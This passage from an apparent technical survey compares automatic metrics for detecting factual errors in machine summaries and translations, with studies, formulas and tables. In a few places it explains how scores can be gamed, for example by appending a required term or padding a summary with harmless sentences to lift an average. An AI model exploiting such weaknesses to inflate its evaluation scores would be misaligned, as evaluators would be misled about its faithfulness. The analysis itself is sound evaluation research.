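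The most recent broad results come from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (November 2025), in which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues compared 48 metrics and LLM judges over 16 language pairs. Based on the challenge sets, they report that current metrics are still susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content and are unstable on low-quality translations.

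In another part of the competition, systems had to mark the exact words that were wrong. In the organisers' example, the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", and a good system should mark "I" and "Spanish". Lavie and colleagues scored the overlap between the characters each system marked and those a human annotator had marked. The best system averaged 13.5% on the main measure, whereas a second human annotator averaged 47.5% on the 14 language pairs that had one. The human figure shows that people often disagree about where an error begins and ends, but the systems still did much worse. The task covers errors of every kind, not only false claims.

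LLM judges did well at ranking whole translation systems, and GPT-4.1 was among the best. It did worse at ranking individual translations of the same text, agreeing with human raters in 48.9% of comparisons, compared with 53.9% for COMET-22, a later version of COMET, and 55.3% for BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues call it surprising that older metrics performed so well and say this needs more analysis, since the texts were longer and harder than in previous years. The language models they tested are more than a year old, so later ones may do better.

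For comparison, the organisers included a metric that reads only the translation, without the source or a reference. It can judge fluency but cannot check whether a number or name is correct. It agreed with the raters in 49.4% of comparisons, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 and not far behind COMET-22. A metric can evidently achieve most of the top score in this test without detecting any mistranslated facts.

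None of this directly repeats Amrhein and Sennrich's measurements on newer metrics. But COMET-22 uses the same type of network as the version they tested, and much of its training data comes from the same 2017 to 2019 competitions, so it would be surprising if the weakness had disappeared without deliberate correction. WMT, the conference that runs the competition, has kept the challenge-set task for 2026.

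Some evaluators instead check names separately. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that a translation task at SemEval-2025, another research competition, used the accuracy of translated names as its official measure for 34 systems. This gives more weight to words that count for little in an average over the whole sentence. However, checks that only look for the right term are easy to cheat, because a system can add the term to the end of its translation.

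## Overlap and embedding scores compared with human judgements of faithfulness

One false word changes overlap and embedding scores very little, as their formulas imply. The scores could still track factual accuracy indirectly if the systems that get facts wrong also stray from the reference in other ways. Checking this requires human judgements of real summaries, and Maynez and colleagues collected a large set in 2020.

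### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC stories. The reference summary for each story is the single sentence the journalist wrote to introduce it, and the systems receive only the text after that sentence. Four systems summarised every article. Three were trained only on XSum, while the fourth, BERTS2S, started from BERT, which had already been trained on a great deal of other text. Maynez and colleagues left out a fifth system, which wrote the sentence about "Zac Goldwin", because its ROUGE scores and BERTScores were so poor.

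Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary, some of which used the reference summary. They marked any words that the article didn't support and classed them as intrinsic or extrinsic, with strict instructions to ignore every other quality of the summary. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in the same way.

| Summaries by | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Hallucinated | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
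|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 0.384 | 0.789 | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
| TranS2S | 0.323 | 0.757 | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| TConvS2S | 0.309 | 0.752 | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% |
| PtGen | 0.300 | 0.743 | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% |
| Journalists (the references) | – | – | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |

BERTS2S had the highest overlap and embedding scores and was also the most faithful system. Both scores rank the other three systems in reverse order of faithfulness, although those three don't differ significantly on ROUGE.

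Results are similar for individual summaries. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore. An entailment classifier did much better, at 0.431, but was still far from reliable. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common, which is about 4% for ROUGE-1 and 19% for the entailment classifier.

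The summaries of the Goldsmith article illustrate a weak positive correlation. ROUGE-1 ranks the accurate summary first and the one that calls Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate" second, at 0.500. The third-ranked summary, at 0.457, begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". It gets the party, first name and outcome wrong, yet scores higher than both the "Goldwin" summary and the one about Sadiq Khan (0.353). ROUGE-2 does better here and ranks the UKIP summary last, at 0.061.

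When Maynez and colleagues used the entailment classifier to choose one of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.384 to 0.359. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S. Choosing at random would have given a ROUGE-1 of about 0.329, with 23.5% of the summaries faithful. They then trained the classifier further on the annotators' labels, and the new choices were 31.7% faithful with a ROUGE-1 of 0.373. This cut the loss in ROUGE-1 by more than half, but BERTS2S alone still had the highest ROUGE-1 of these three sets of summaries, so choosing between them by ROUGE would have selected the least faithful set.

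### When the reference contains unsupported claims

Repeating an unsupported claim from the reference raises a system's score, and more than three quarters of the references contain something that the article doesn't support (last row of the table). Most of this unsupported content is probably true, though Maynez and colleagues assumed so and did not check. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency but never says that he holds the office.

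Word overlap with such references rewards guessing, too. Let F be a summary's present ROUGE-1 score, M the number of matching words, and T the total number of words in the summary and the reference, so that F = 2M/T. The system now adds one more word, which has a probability p of matching the reference. The expected score becomes 2(M + p)/(T + 1), and this is higher than before if

$$p > \frac{M}{T} = \frac{F}{2}$$

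For a summary with BERTS2S's average score of 0.384, adding a detail raises the expected score if the detail has more than a 19% chance of appearing in the reference. If the summary and the reference are both 20 words long, a detail that appears in the reference raises the score by 0.039, and one that doesn't lowers it by 0.009. The calculation ignores the source article, so these changes are the same whether or not the article supports the detail.

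Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this effect on a real system in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. They had BART summarise the XSum test articles, then looked for names, dates and amounts in each summary that were not in the article. Their program replaced each of these with something of the same type from the article, and a classifier chose between the variants and the original. For instance, one summary dated Ban Ki-moon's election to a second term as UN Secretary-General to 2007, a year not in the article, and the program changed this to 21 June 2011.

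The program changed 13.3% of the summaries. Two expert annotators judged a random 95 of them before and after.

| Changed summaries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (human judgement) | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination (human judgement) | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination (human judgement) | 1.7% | 29.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.386 | 0.366 |
| BERTScore | 0.916 | 0.911 |

After the correction, the share of faithful summaries more than doubled, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell. With only 95 summaries, the percentages are uncertain by about ten points either way, but the improvement is much larger. Before the correction, fewer than a quarter of these summaries were faithful, yet their ROUGE-L was slightly higher than BART's average over the whole test set (0.370).

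Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to hallucinations in the references, which BART had partly reproduced and been "incorrectly rewarded" for. Some of the fall was probably correct, because the program sometimes put in the wrong name or number, as the rise in intrinsic errors shows. But swapping one wrong word for another hardly changes ROUGE, so for the average to drop, the words BART took from outside the article must have matched the reference more often than the replacements did.

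Some of those words were also true. BART wrote that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at 87, which was correct but not in the article, and the program changed his age to 39. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in BART's XSum summaries. Apart from a few intrinsic errors, 30.4% of these details did not follow from the article, and just over half of those were true.

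This looks very different from Maynez and colleagues' finding that about nine in ten of BERTS2S's hallucinated summaries were not factual. BART is a stronger system, but the two studies also counted differently. Cao and colleagues judged one detail at a time, while Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, which a single false detail can make non-factual, and counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed.

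Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 had a lower correlation with factuality (0.125) than with faithfulness, and that BERTScore's correlation with factuality was 0.116. These figures don't support the idea that ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness because it rewards true background knowledge, since it should then be a better measure of factuality. However, few of the summaries were factual, which makes a high correlation harder to reach.

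Some datasets have more faithful references. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared XSum with CNN/DailyMail, whose references are bullet-point highlights of each article. It found that reference-based scores agree better with human ratings of a quality when the references have that quality. On XSum, where people rated the references very low for faithfulness and relevance, the scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of either quality. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of relevance.

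Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people rate human-written references from five other collections alongside summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale, but annotators found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. Metrics that reward similarity to the reference should reward fewer unsupported claims on collections like these than on XSum.

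### Inserted errors and real ones

The correlations on XSum seem to conflict with GO FIGURE, in which Gabriel and colleagues found that ROUGE-2, ROUGE-3 (runs of three words) and BERTScore responded fairly well to errors. They inserted errors into 500 reference summaries each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a collection of chat conversation summaries. They then correlated the average score at each error level with the number of errors, so an ideal metric would have a correlation of −1. For errors such as a swapped name or pronoun in XSum summaries, the correlation was −1.00 for BERTScore, −0.97 for ROUGE-2 and −0.87 for ROUGE-3.

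The scores themselves moved very little.

| XSum summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.1061 | 0.0256 | 0.8376 |
| With up to three wrong names or pronouns | 0.1033 | 0.0249 | 0.8321 |
| With up to three negated verbs or reversed adjectives | 0.1092 | 0.0252 | 0.8326 |
| Summary of an unrelated article | 0.0544 | 0.0039 | 0.8008 |

The ROUGE scores are low because Gabriel and colleagues compared each summary with the whole article instead of with a reference. Wrong names lowered BERTScore by 0.0055, about 15% of the gap in score between the right summary and a summary of another article. The drop in ROUGE-2 was only 3% of the corresponding gap. Many of the one-sentence summaries had too few names or verbs to fit three errors, so at the highest error level they averaged between one and two errors.

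ROUGE-1 even rose when the errors were negations and reversed adjectives. By the guessing formula, at a score of 0.106, an extra word raises the expected score if it has more than about a 5% chance of matching. Most news articles contain the word "not", so adding it may have raised the score.

A perfect correlation can go with such small changes because the same 500 summaries appear at every level. Suppose each error lowers the score by d, the number of errors has a standard deviation of s, and everything else that differs between the texts gives the score a standard deviation of σ. The size of the correlation is then

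$$|r| = \frac{d\,s}{\sqrt{d^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If the texts differ only in their errors, σ, the spread in scores from other causes, is close to zero. The correlation r between score and error level is then close to 1 in size, however small d, the drop in score per level, is. Summaries of different articles also differ in length, wording and topic, which raises σ. In Gabriel and colleagues' XSum test, each further level of wrong names lowered BERTScore by about 0.0016. With that d, a standard deviation s of 0.8 in error level, and an illustrative σ of 0.01, the correlation is only 0.13 in size.

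Gabriel and colleagues got similar results on real summaries when they counted the errors in 250 XSum summaries and 250 chat summaries written by T5, a language model. On XSum, the correlation with the number of errors was −0.17 for BERTScore, −0.12 for ROUGE-3 and −0.10 for ROUGE-2. On the chat summaries, BERTScore's correlation was 0.03, slightly in the wrong direction. Annotators agreed only moderately about the errors, which lowers any metric's correlation. But the inserted-error test had shown only that some scores fall as errors increase.

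Averages are more informative for deciding which system is best. *CHI* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using SummEval, a set of human ratings for CNN/DailyMail summaries. One averages each of 16 systems' scores over 100 articles and compares the systems, which removes much of the variation between texts. The other compares all 1,600 summaries individually, which is what matters for flagging a false summary before a user sees it. In SummEval, 81.6% of the summaries have the highest possible rating for consistency with the article. No metric can correlate strongly with ratings that vary so little, so a low correlation on SummEval is partly due to the dataset.

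### Comparing with the source instead

Developers could avoid relying on unfaithful references by using the same overlap or embedding formula to compare the summary with the source. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) tested this in *FEQA*, along with their own metric of the same name, which turns the summary into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. They collected human judgements of single sentences from systems trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, excluding sentences copied from the source. The table gives Pearson correlations with those judgements. The comparisons with the source cover 748 CNN/DailyMail sentences and 286 XSum sentences.

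| Score | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 against the reference | 0.153 | 0.054 |
| ROUGE-1 against the source | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Entailment | 0.028 | −0.056 |
| FEQA | 0.320 | 0.263 |

On XSum, only FEQA had a statistically significant correlation with human judgements of faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues write that on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE does significantly worse against the reference than against the source, but the coefficients they report are close, and some are higher for the reference. *FFCI* (2020) also found low correlations on XSum for ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, whether summaries were scored against the reference or the source.

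Overlap with the source mainly measures copying. This helps a little on CNN/DailyMail, where the systems copy heavily and a sentence that departs from the article's wording is more likely to be wrong. Leaving out exact copies removed the easiest cases, so the correlation would probably be higher on complete summaries. On XSum, nearly every sentence uses new wording, whether or not it is true. At least 97% of the three-word sequences in the sentences that annotators judged do not appear in the article.

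BERTScore can be high when two sentences merely share a topic. One article says that the black poplar is among the rarest native trees in the UK. A system wrote that "Northern Ireland's first trees" were on a list of the year's best trees from the "Welsh Architecture Trust". The two sentences have a BERTScore of 0.831.

Comparing a summary with its source can also penalize good human writing. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found that human references had the lowest ROUGE and BERTScore similarity to their articles of all the summaries it tested, including those by language models. The paper points out that people use synonyms and add background knowledge.

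Entailment scores had correlations near zero in Durmus and colleagues' study, although entailment was the best score in Maynez and colleagues' study. Maynez and colleagues' own question-answering score reached only 0.044, so the two studies reached opposite conclusions about which method works on the same collection of BBC articles. Maynez and colleagues used a version of BERT as their entailment classifier, while Durmus and colleagues used an older network that they suspect relied on shared words. A result for one entailment or question-answering metric is therefore weak evidence about another.

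### Newer models and other kinds of text

All of those summaries came from systems that developers would no longer use. Today's language models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the scores more or less reliable. Fluent output leaves fewer clumsy sentences for a metric to detect, but it also removes some of the variation in wording that hides a factual error's effect on the score.

*MedMeta* (2026) comes close to a minimal-pair test on newer models. It asked six models to write the conclusion of a medical review, once from the correct evidence and once from evidence with its findings negated, and compared each conclusion with the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average BERTScore was 0.855 with the correct evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence, while o4-mini's was 0.835 and 0.840. In four of the six cases, the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher, though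 every difference was within the margin of error. Some models may have ignored the false evidence and still reached the right conclusion, which would shrink the gap. But *MedMeta* describes the conclusions from negated evidence as false, and BERTScore rated them as highly as the conclusions from correct evidence.

A re-test of entailment was less discouraging. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested three entailment scores on clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best score had a correlation of 0.304 with human ratings of faithfulness. This is lower than Maynez and colleagues' 0.431, but with only 51 rated summaries, the true value could be from about 0.03 to 0.54. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, the errors that most need checking against the source.

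Results for the older scores vary widely with the type of text. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven sets of human ratings, mostly of summaries by older models. On SummEval's news summaries, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.55 and BERTScore 0.53. Some correlations on long documents were negative, with BLEU at −0.61 for accuracy on scientific papers and BERTScore at −0.46 on government reports. These figures probably compare systems rather than single summaries, because one LLM judge reached 1.0 on a set with only six systems. With so few systems, one or two changes in rank can shift the correlation a lot.

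The long-document ratings appear to come from an earlier study, *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022), whose findings may help explain the negative correlations. Koh and colleagues gave summarisers either the opening of a document or sentences selected from it for their overlap with the reference. With the selected sentences, BART's ROUGE-1 on government reports rose from 0.566 to 0.631. Annotators found summaries made from selected sentences more relevant overall, but often less factually consistent. Koh and colleagues think the models made more mistakes because the selected sentences did not follow from each other.

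Overlap scores sometimes correlate much better with human judgements. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), which studied summaries of political viewpoints, reports moderate correlations of 0.376 to 0.527 for ROUGE and BERTScore, higher than those for BLEURT and one of the entailment metrics. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.629 with human ratings of faithfulness on one question-answering dataset, and BERTScore 0.502. On another dataset, ROUGE-1 fell to 0.235 and BERTScore to 0.378. Overlap probably works best when a faithful answer has to repeat particular words, such as a name or a date.

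## How metrics that check a summary against its source work

A metric that checks a summary against its source should penalise a wrong month more than a harmless rewording. Whether it does depends largely on how it splits the text and how it combines the checks on each piece into one score.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Like FEQA, some metrics put the same questions to the summary and its source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced one called QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Their program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions that have those phrases as answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The program then compares the two answers by the words they share, using the same F1 as ROUGE-1, and averages the results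 over K questions (normally 20):

$$\text{QAGS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_1\big(a_k^{\text{source}},\, a_k^{\text{summary}}\big)$$

In one example, a news article reports that Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall in London. The summary names the attacker as Faisal Khan and puts the attack in a Cambridge University building. The two answers about the place share no words, so that question scores 0. But "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan" share one of their two words, so the wrong name still scores 0.5.

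QAGS makes the opposite mistake with an article about the mummified birds of ancient Egypt. The question is where the birds were found, and the answers are "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt". Both are correct, but they score 0 because they share no words. The answering model also makes two mistakes with this article. On the four questions that Wang and colleagues print for each summary, the false summary averages about 0.4 and the essentially accurate one 0.25. Four questions are too few for a fair test, but they show how QAGS can have the same problems as word-overlap metrics because its last step compares answers by the words they share.

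QAGS was still a clear improvement on the older scores. On 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, its correlation with human judgements of consistency was 0.545, compared with 0.297 for the best overlap score. On XSum its correlation was only 0.175, compared with 0.132 for ROUGE-1, even though Wang and colleagues had restored the journalist's introductory sentence to the top of each article because it often contains facts missing from the rest.

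Wang and colleagues also checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand. The answering model got 32.5% of them wrong when reading the article, even though it contained an answer, and only 1.75% wrong when reading the much shorter summary. For another 8%, both answers were right, but their wording differed too much for F1 to match them.

Because each question concerns one phrase, a metric like this should be able to identify the wrong phrase. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, using two later metrics of the same type, QuestEval and QAFactEval. Both often did well at deciding whether a summary contained an error, but they were worse at locating it than a trivial program that flags every noun, number, adjective and pronoun missing from the source.

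However, a question written from a false summary often repeats the false part. For example, one summary correctly mentions collecting matchbox labels but adds an invented "15 years". The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", which can't be answered from the source, so the metric marks the correct phrase as an error. On one set of XSum summaries containing errors, 93% of QAFactEval's questions included a detail that the article did not support. This has little effect on the overall rating, since the summary is false anyway, but it makes the metric unreliable for finding which parts to correct.

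Writing better questions doesn't seem to help. Human annotators wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, and none of the lengths located errors better than the automatic questions did. Short questions avoid repeating errors but are often ambiguous ("Where was there heavy rain?" can have several answers in a long article), while long ones repeat more of the summary. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a long question and its answer together contain nearly everything in the original sentence, so checking them is an indirect test of entailment. They recommend testing entailment directly.

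### Checking whether the source entails the summary

Entailment classifiers take two texts and estimate the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Most were trained on pairs of single sentences, and they performed poorly when applied to summaries. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) found that BERT trained on a standard entailment dataset reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, where guessing gets 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches.

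The metric FactCC was trained on about a million artificial examples, which a rule-based program made from random sentences in news articles. The program made false sentences by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". It made true sentences with new wording by translating the originals into another language and back. BERT then learned to tell the true sentences from the false ones, given the article. This amounts to training on the minimal pairs and fact-preserving edits that other researchers use for testing. It raised balanced accuracy to 74.2% on 503 sentences from real summarisers.

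Real errors are more varied than the ones rules can produce, though. In one training example, the rule turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the article. Kryściński and colleagues report that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce by rule. Huang and colleagues describe the rules as a bottleneck for the same reason. The true training sentences also stay close to single sentences in the source, which may explain why FactCC fails on heavily reworded summaries, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022).

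Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, went back to ordinary entailment classifiers and argued that earlier researchers had been feeding them texts of the wrong size. In their example, the last of a summary's three sentences is unsupported. Given the whole document and the whole summary, the classifier put the probability of entailment at 0.91. SummaC instead tests every sentence of the summary against every sentence of the document:

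| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of the metric takes the highest value in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and averages these over the summary. If E_ij is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

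$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

The example scores 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would score 0.985.

Taking the highest value can miss support that is spread over several sentences. If an article reads "The council met on Tuesday. It voted to close the library", neither sentence alone establishes that the council voted to close the library. Kryściński and colleagues had rejected sentence-by-sentence checking for this reason and gave FactCC the whole article.

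The highest value is also sensitive to noise. Suppose the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support each time it compares an unsupported claim with a document sentence. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 4% for a document of four sentences and 39% for one of 50. A second version of SummaC tries to reduce this problem by sorting each column's values into 50 bins and learning how much weight to give each bin. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets, about five points higher than earlier metrics.

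### How an average hides one false sentence

The average over summary sentences causes a different problem. Suppose a summary has two well-supported sentences that score 0.95 each and a false one that scores 0.05. The average is

$$\frac{0.95+0.95+0.05}{3}=0.65$$

If the writer adds one more harmless sentence that scores 0.95, the average rises to

$$\frac{0.95+0.95+0.95+0.05}{4}=0.725$$

A developer who rejects every summary scoring below 0.7 would now accept this one, even though it still contains the false sentence. On these figures, one false sentence among n lowers the average by 0.9/n, which is only 0.09 in a ten-sentence summary.

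A change of wording can easily cost more than that. Suppose another ten-sentence summary is entirely faithful but uses its own words, and the classifier gives each sentence 0.85 instead of 0.95. Its average is 0.85, while the closely worded summary with the false sentence gets 0.86. **So a metric can detect a false sentence almost perfectly and still rank the summary containing it above a faithful one.**

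Scoring a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence would fix both cases, since the false sentence would give the summary a score of 0.05 however many other sentences it had. But then one mistake by the classifier is enough to get a faithful summary rejected. If the classifier wrongly gives a low score to 5% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, the metric will reject about 40% of faithful ten-sentence summaries.

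Question-answering metrics also average their scores across questions. *TRUE* (2022), which compares source-checking metrics, includes an article about the French politician François Fillon. The article reports claims that his wife "was paid for fake work", but the generated summary changes this to claims that "she worked illegally". Most questions about the summary have the same answer in both texts, so the overall score stays high.

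### Models trained to check claims

Zha, Yang and colleagues introduced AlignScore in 2023. Unlike FactCC, which was trained on one kind of artificial data, AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection. The researchers recast every task as judging whether one text supports another. To score a summary, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against the chunk that best supports it, and averages those scores. Larger chunks are more likely to contain all the evidence for a claim, but averaging still reduces the effect of a single error on the score.

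MiniCheck, by Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), is trained on artificial data designed to make the model combine evidence. GPT-4 writes a document in which a claim follows only from two sentences taken together. Removing one sentence gives a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. Because the claim is the same in both cases, the model can't succeed by learning what false claims tend to look like.

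Small models matter because a checker may have to run once for every sentence of every output. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the page that introduces the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, checking all the benchmark's examples could cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. A later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck led the leaderboard when the page was published, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this result to how MiniCheck's developers selected the training data, which they have kept private.

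Trained checkers also produce some widely quoted hallucination rates. The company Vectara has ranked language models since 2023 with its own detector, HHEM. In *GauntletScore* (2026), Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on Vectara's table of 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6% on the same table.

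Such a rate includes the detector's own mistakes. If a share h of summaries contain hallucinations, and the detector catches a share c of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the reported rate is

$$hc + (1-h)f$$

Suppose a metric catches 70% of summaries that contain hallucinations (c = 0.7) and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't (f = 0.05). If a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, its reported rate will be 6.3%, mostly from false alarms. f may be higher for a newer model that rewords its sources more freely, which would raise its reported rate even if it made no more errors.

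### Splitting a text into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, some true and some false. FActScore, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), therefore uses a language model to break a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library in March" becomes three claims: that the council voted to close the library, that it voted on Tuesday, and that the closure is in March. For each claim, the program looks up passages in a knowledge source and asks a language model whether they support it. The score is the share of claims with support:

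$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Min and colleagues split biographies written by language models into individual claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Human annotators found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. That figure is now of historical interest, but the method is still used.

The result shows which claims failed, which is more useful to an editor than a single score for the whole text. The overall score is still an average, so a text with nine supported claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten trivial true claims raises the score to 0.95. The score also depends on how finely the program divides the text, because splitting a true sentence into five claims instead of two gives that sentence more weight.

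FActScore doesn't penalise leaving things out, so a biography consisting of one safe statement can score 1. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*, where they looked up claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. They chose a number K of supported claims that a reader might want, and combined precision P with a form of recall. If S is the number of supported claims, then

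$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

With K = 20, a single true claim scores 0.095, while a response in which 19 of 20 claims have support scores 0.95. The choice of K determines how much the score rewards length.

### Language models as judges

The simplest method to set up is to give a general-purpose language model the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. *ThinknCheck* (2026) includes a typical prompt, used to create training data for a smaller checker. The prompt assigns the model the role of expert fact checker, instructs it to use "only" the facts in the document, and requests short reasoning followed by "YES" or "NO". A model used this way can handle paraphrases and evidence spread over several sentences without a special procedure for either.

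But the judge also has knowledge of its own, so it may accept a true fact that the source lacks. The prompt in *ThinknCheck* may encourage this, because it tells the model that it has "access to a wealth of information".

How well a metric works depends heavily on which language model it uses as the judge. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested several models on the LLM-AggreFact datasets. On CNN news summaries, Llama 3.1 scored 48.5 out of 100 with 8 billion parameters and 77.7 with 405 billion. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.1 and GPT-4o scored 71.4.

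Judges may also favour responses from models related to them. To reduce this risk, FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) released with 1,719 test examples, combines the scores of several judges. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the judges first check whether a response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports the response. Without the first check, an answer that says almost nothing would pass easily.

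Another way to improve a judge is to show it hallucinations that people have already marked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which Vectara built to do this because of the limits of existing detectors. Vectara reports that giving the judge a varied set of these examples substantially improves its evaluations.

### How well the methods do

*TRUE* tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims from fact-checking collections. It reports the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a metric scores a random consistent text higher than a random inconsistent one, so guessing gets 50%. The table shows the average over nine datasets, leaving out two that overlap with SummaC's training data, and the results for two individual datasets.

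| Metric | Average AUC | PAWS (paraphrases) | BEGIN (chatbot replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large entailment model | 81.5 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 81.4 | 88.2 | 82.0 |
| Q² (question answering) | 80.7 | 89.7 | 79.7 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 71.4 | 69.2 | 84.1 |
| BERTScore against the source | 71.4 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
| Shared words (F1) | 63.8 | 51.1 | 86.4 |
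| Average of the top three metrics | 86.0 | 91.2 | 86.2 |

PAWS, the collection of closely worded sentence pairs, comes closest to a minimal-pair test. One pair swaps the producer and the drummer on a recording. Counting shared words does no better than chance on this dataset, while the three best metrics are right in 86% to 90% of comparisons. On BEGIN, counting shared words beats all three, because the unsupported replies share far fewer words with the source than the supported ones do. A researcher who tested only on BEGIN would conclude that source-checking metrics are unnecessary.

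Entailment and question-answering metrics did about equally well, and averaging the top three metrics worked better than using any one of them, so their mistakes must partly differ. Some of their advantage comes from model size. The large entailment model and Q² both use networks with 11 billion parameters, and a smaller version of the entailment model averaged 76.8. The top metrics did worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens.

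Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. *TRUE* examined 80 texts that all three top metrics had misclassified and found that 35 had the wrong human label. In a random sample of 100 texts, 10 were mislabeled, so a metric that agreed perfectly with the labels would repeat the annotators' errors.

The summaries in *TRUE* came from older systems. In 2023, Tang, Goyal and colleagues combined earlier datasets into AggreFact, sorted them by type of summariser, and found that much of the recent progress in detecting errors had been on summaries from the oldest systems. LLM-AggreFact extends the collection to outputs from large language models and has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets. Its leaderboard reports balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets, with each weighted equally.

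On 15 November 2026, models that their developers call decision models held the top five places. These models answer a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of writing text. The table also includes GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose language model. Hobbs and Hinson, who own shares in the company that sells GauntletScore, reported its result themselves.

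| System | Average | CNN news summaries | WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
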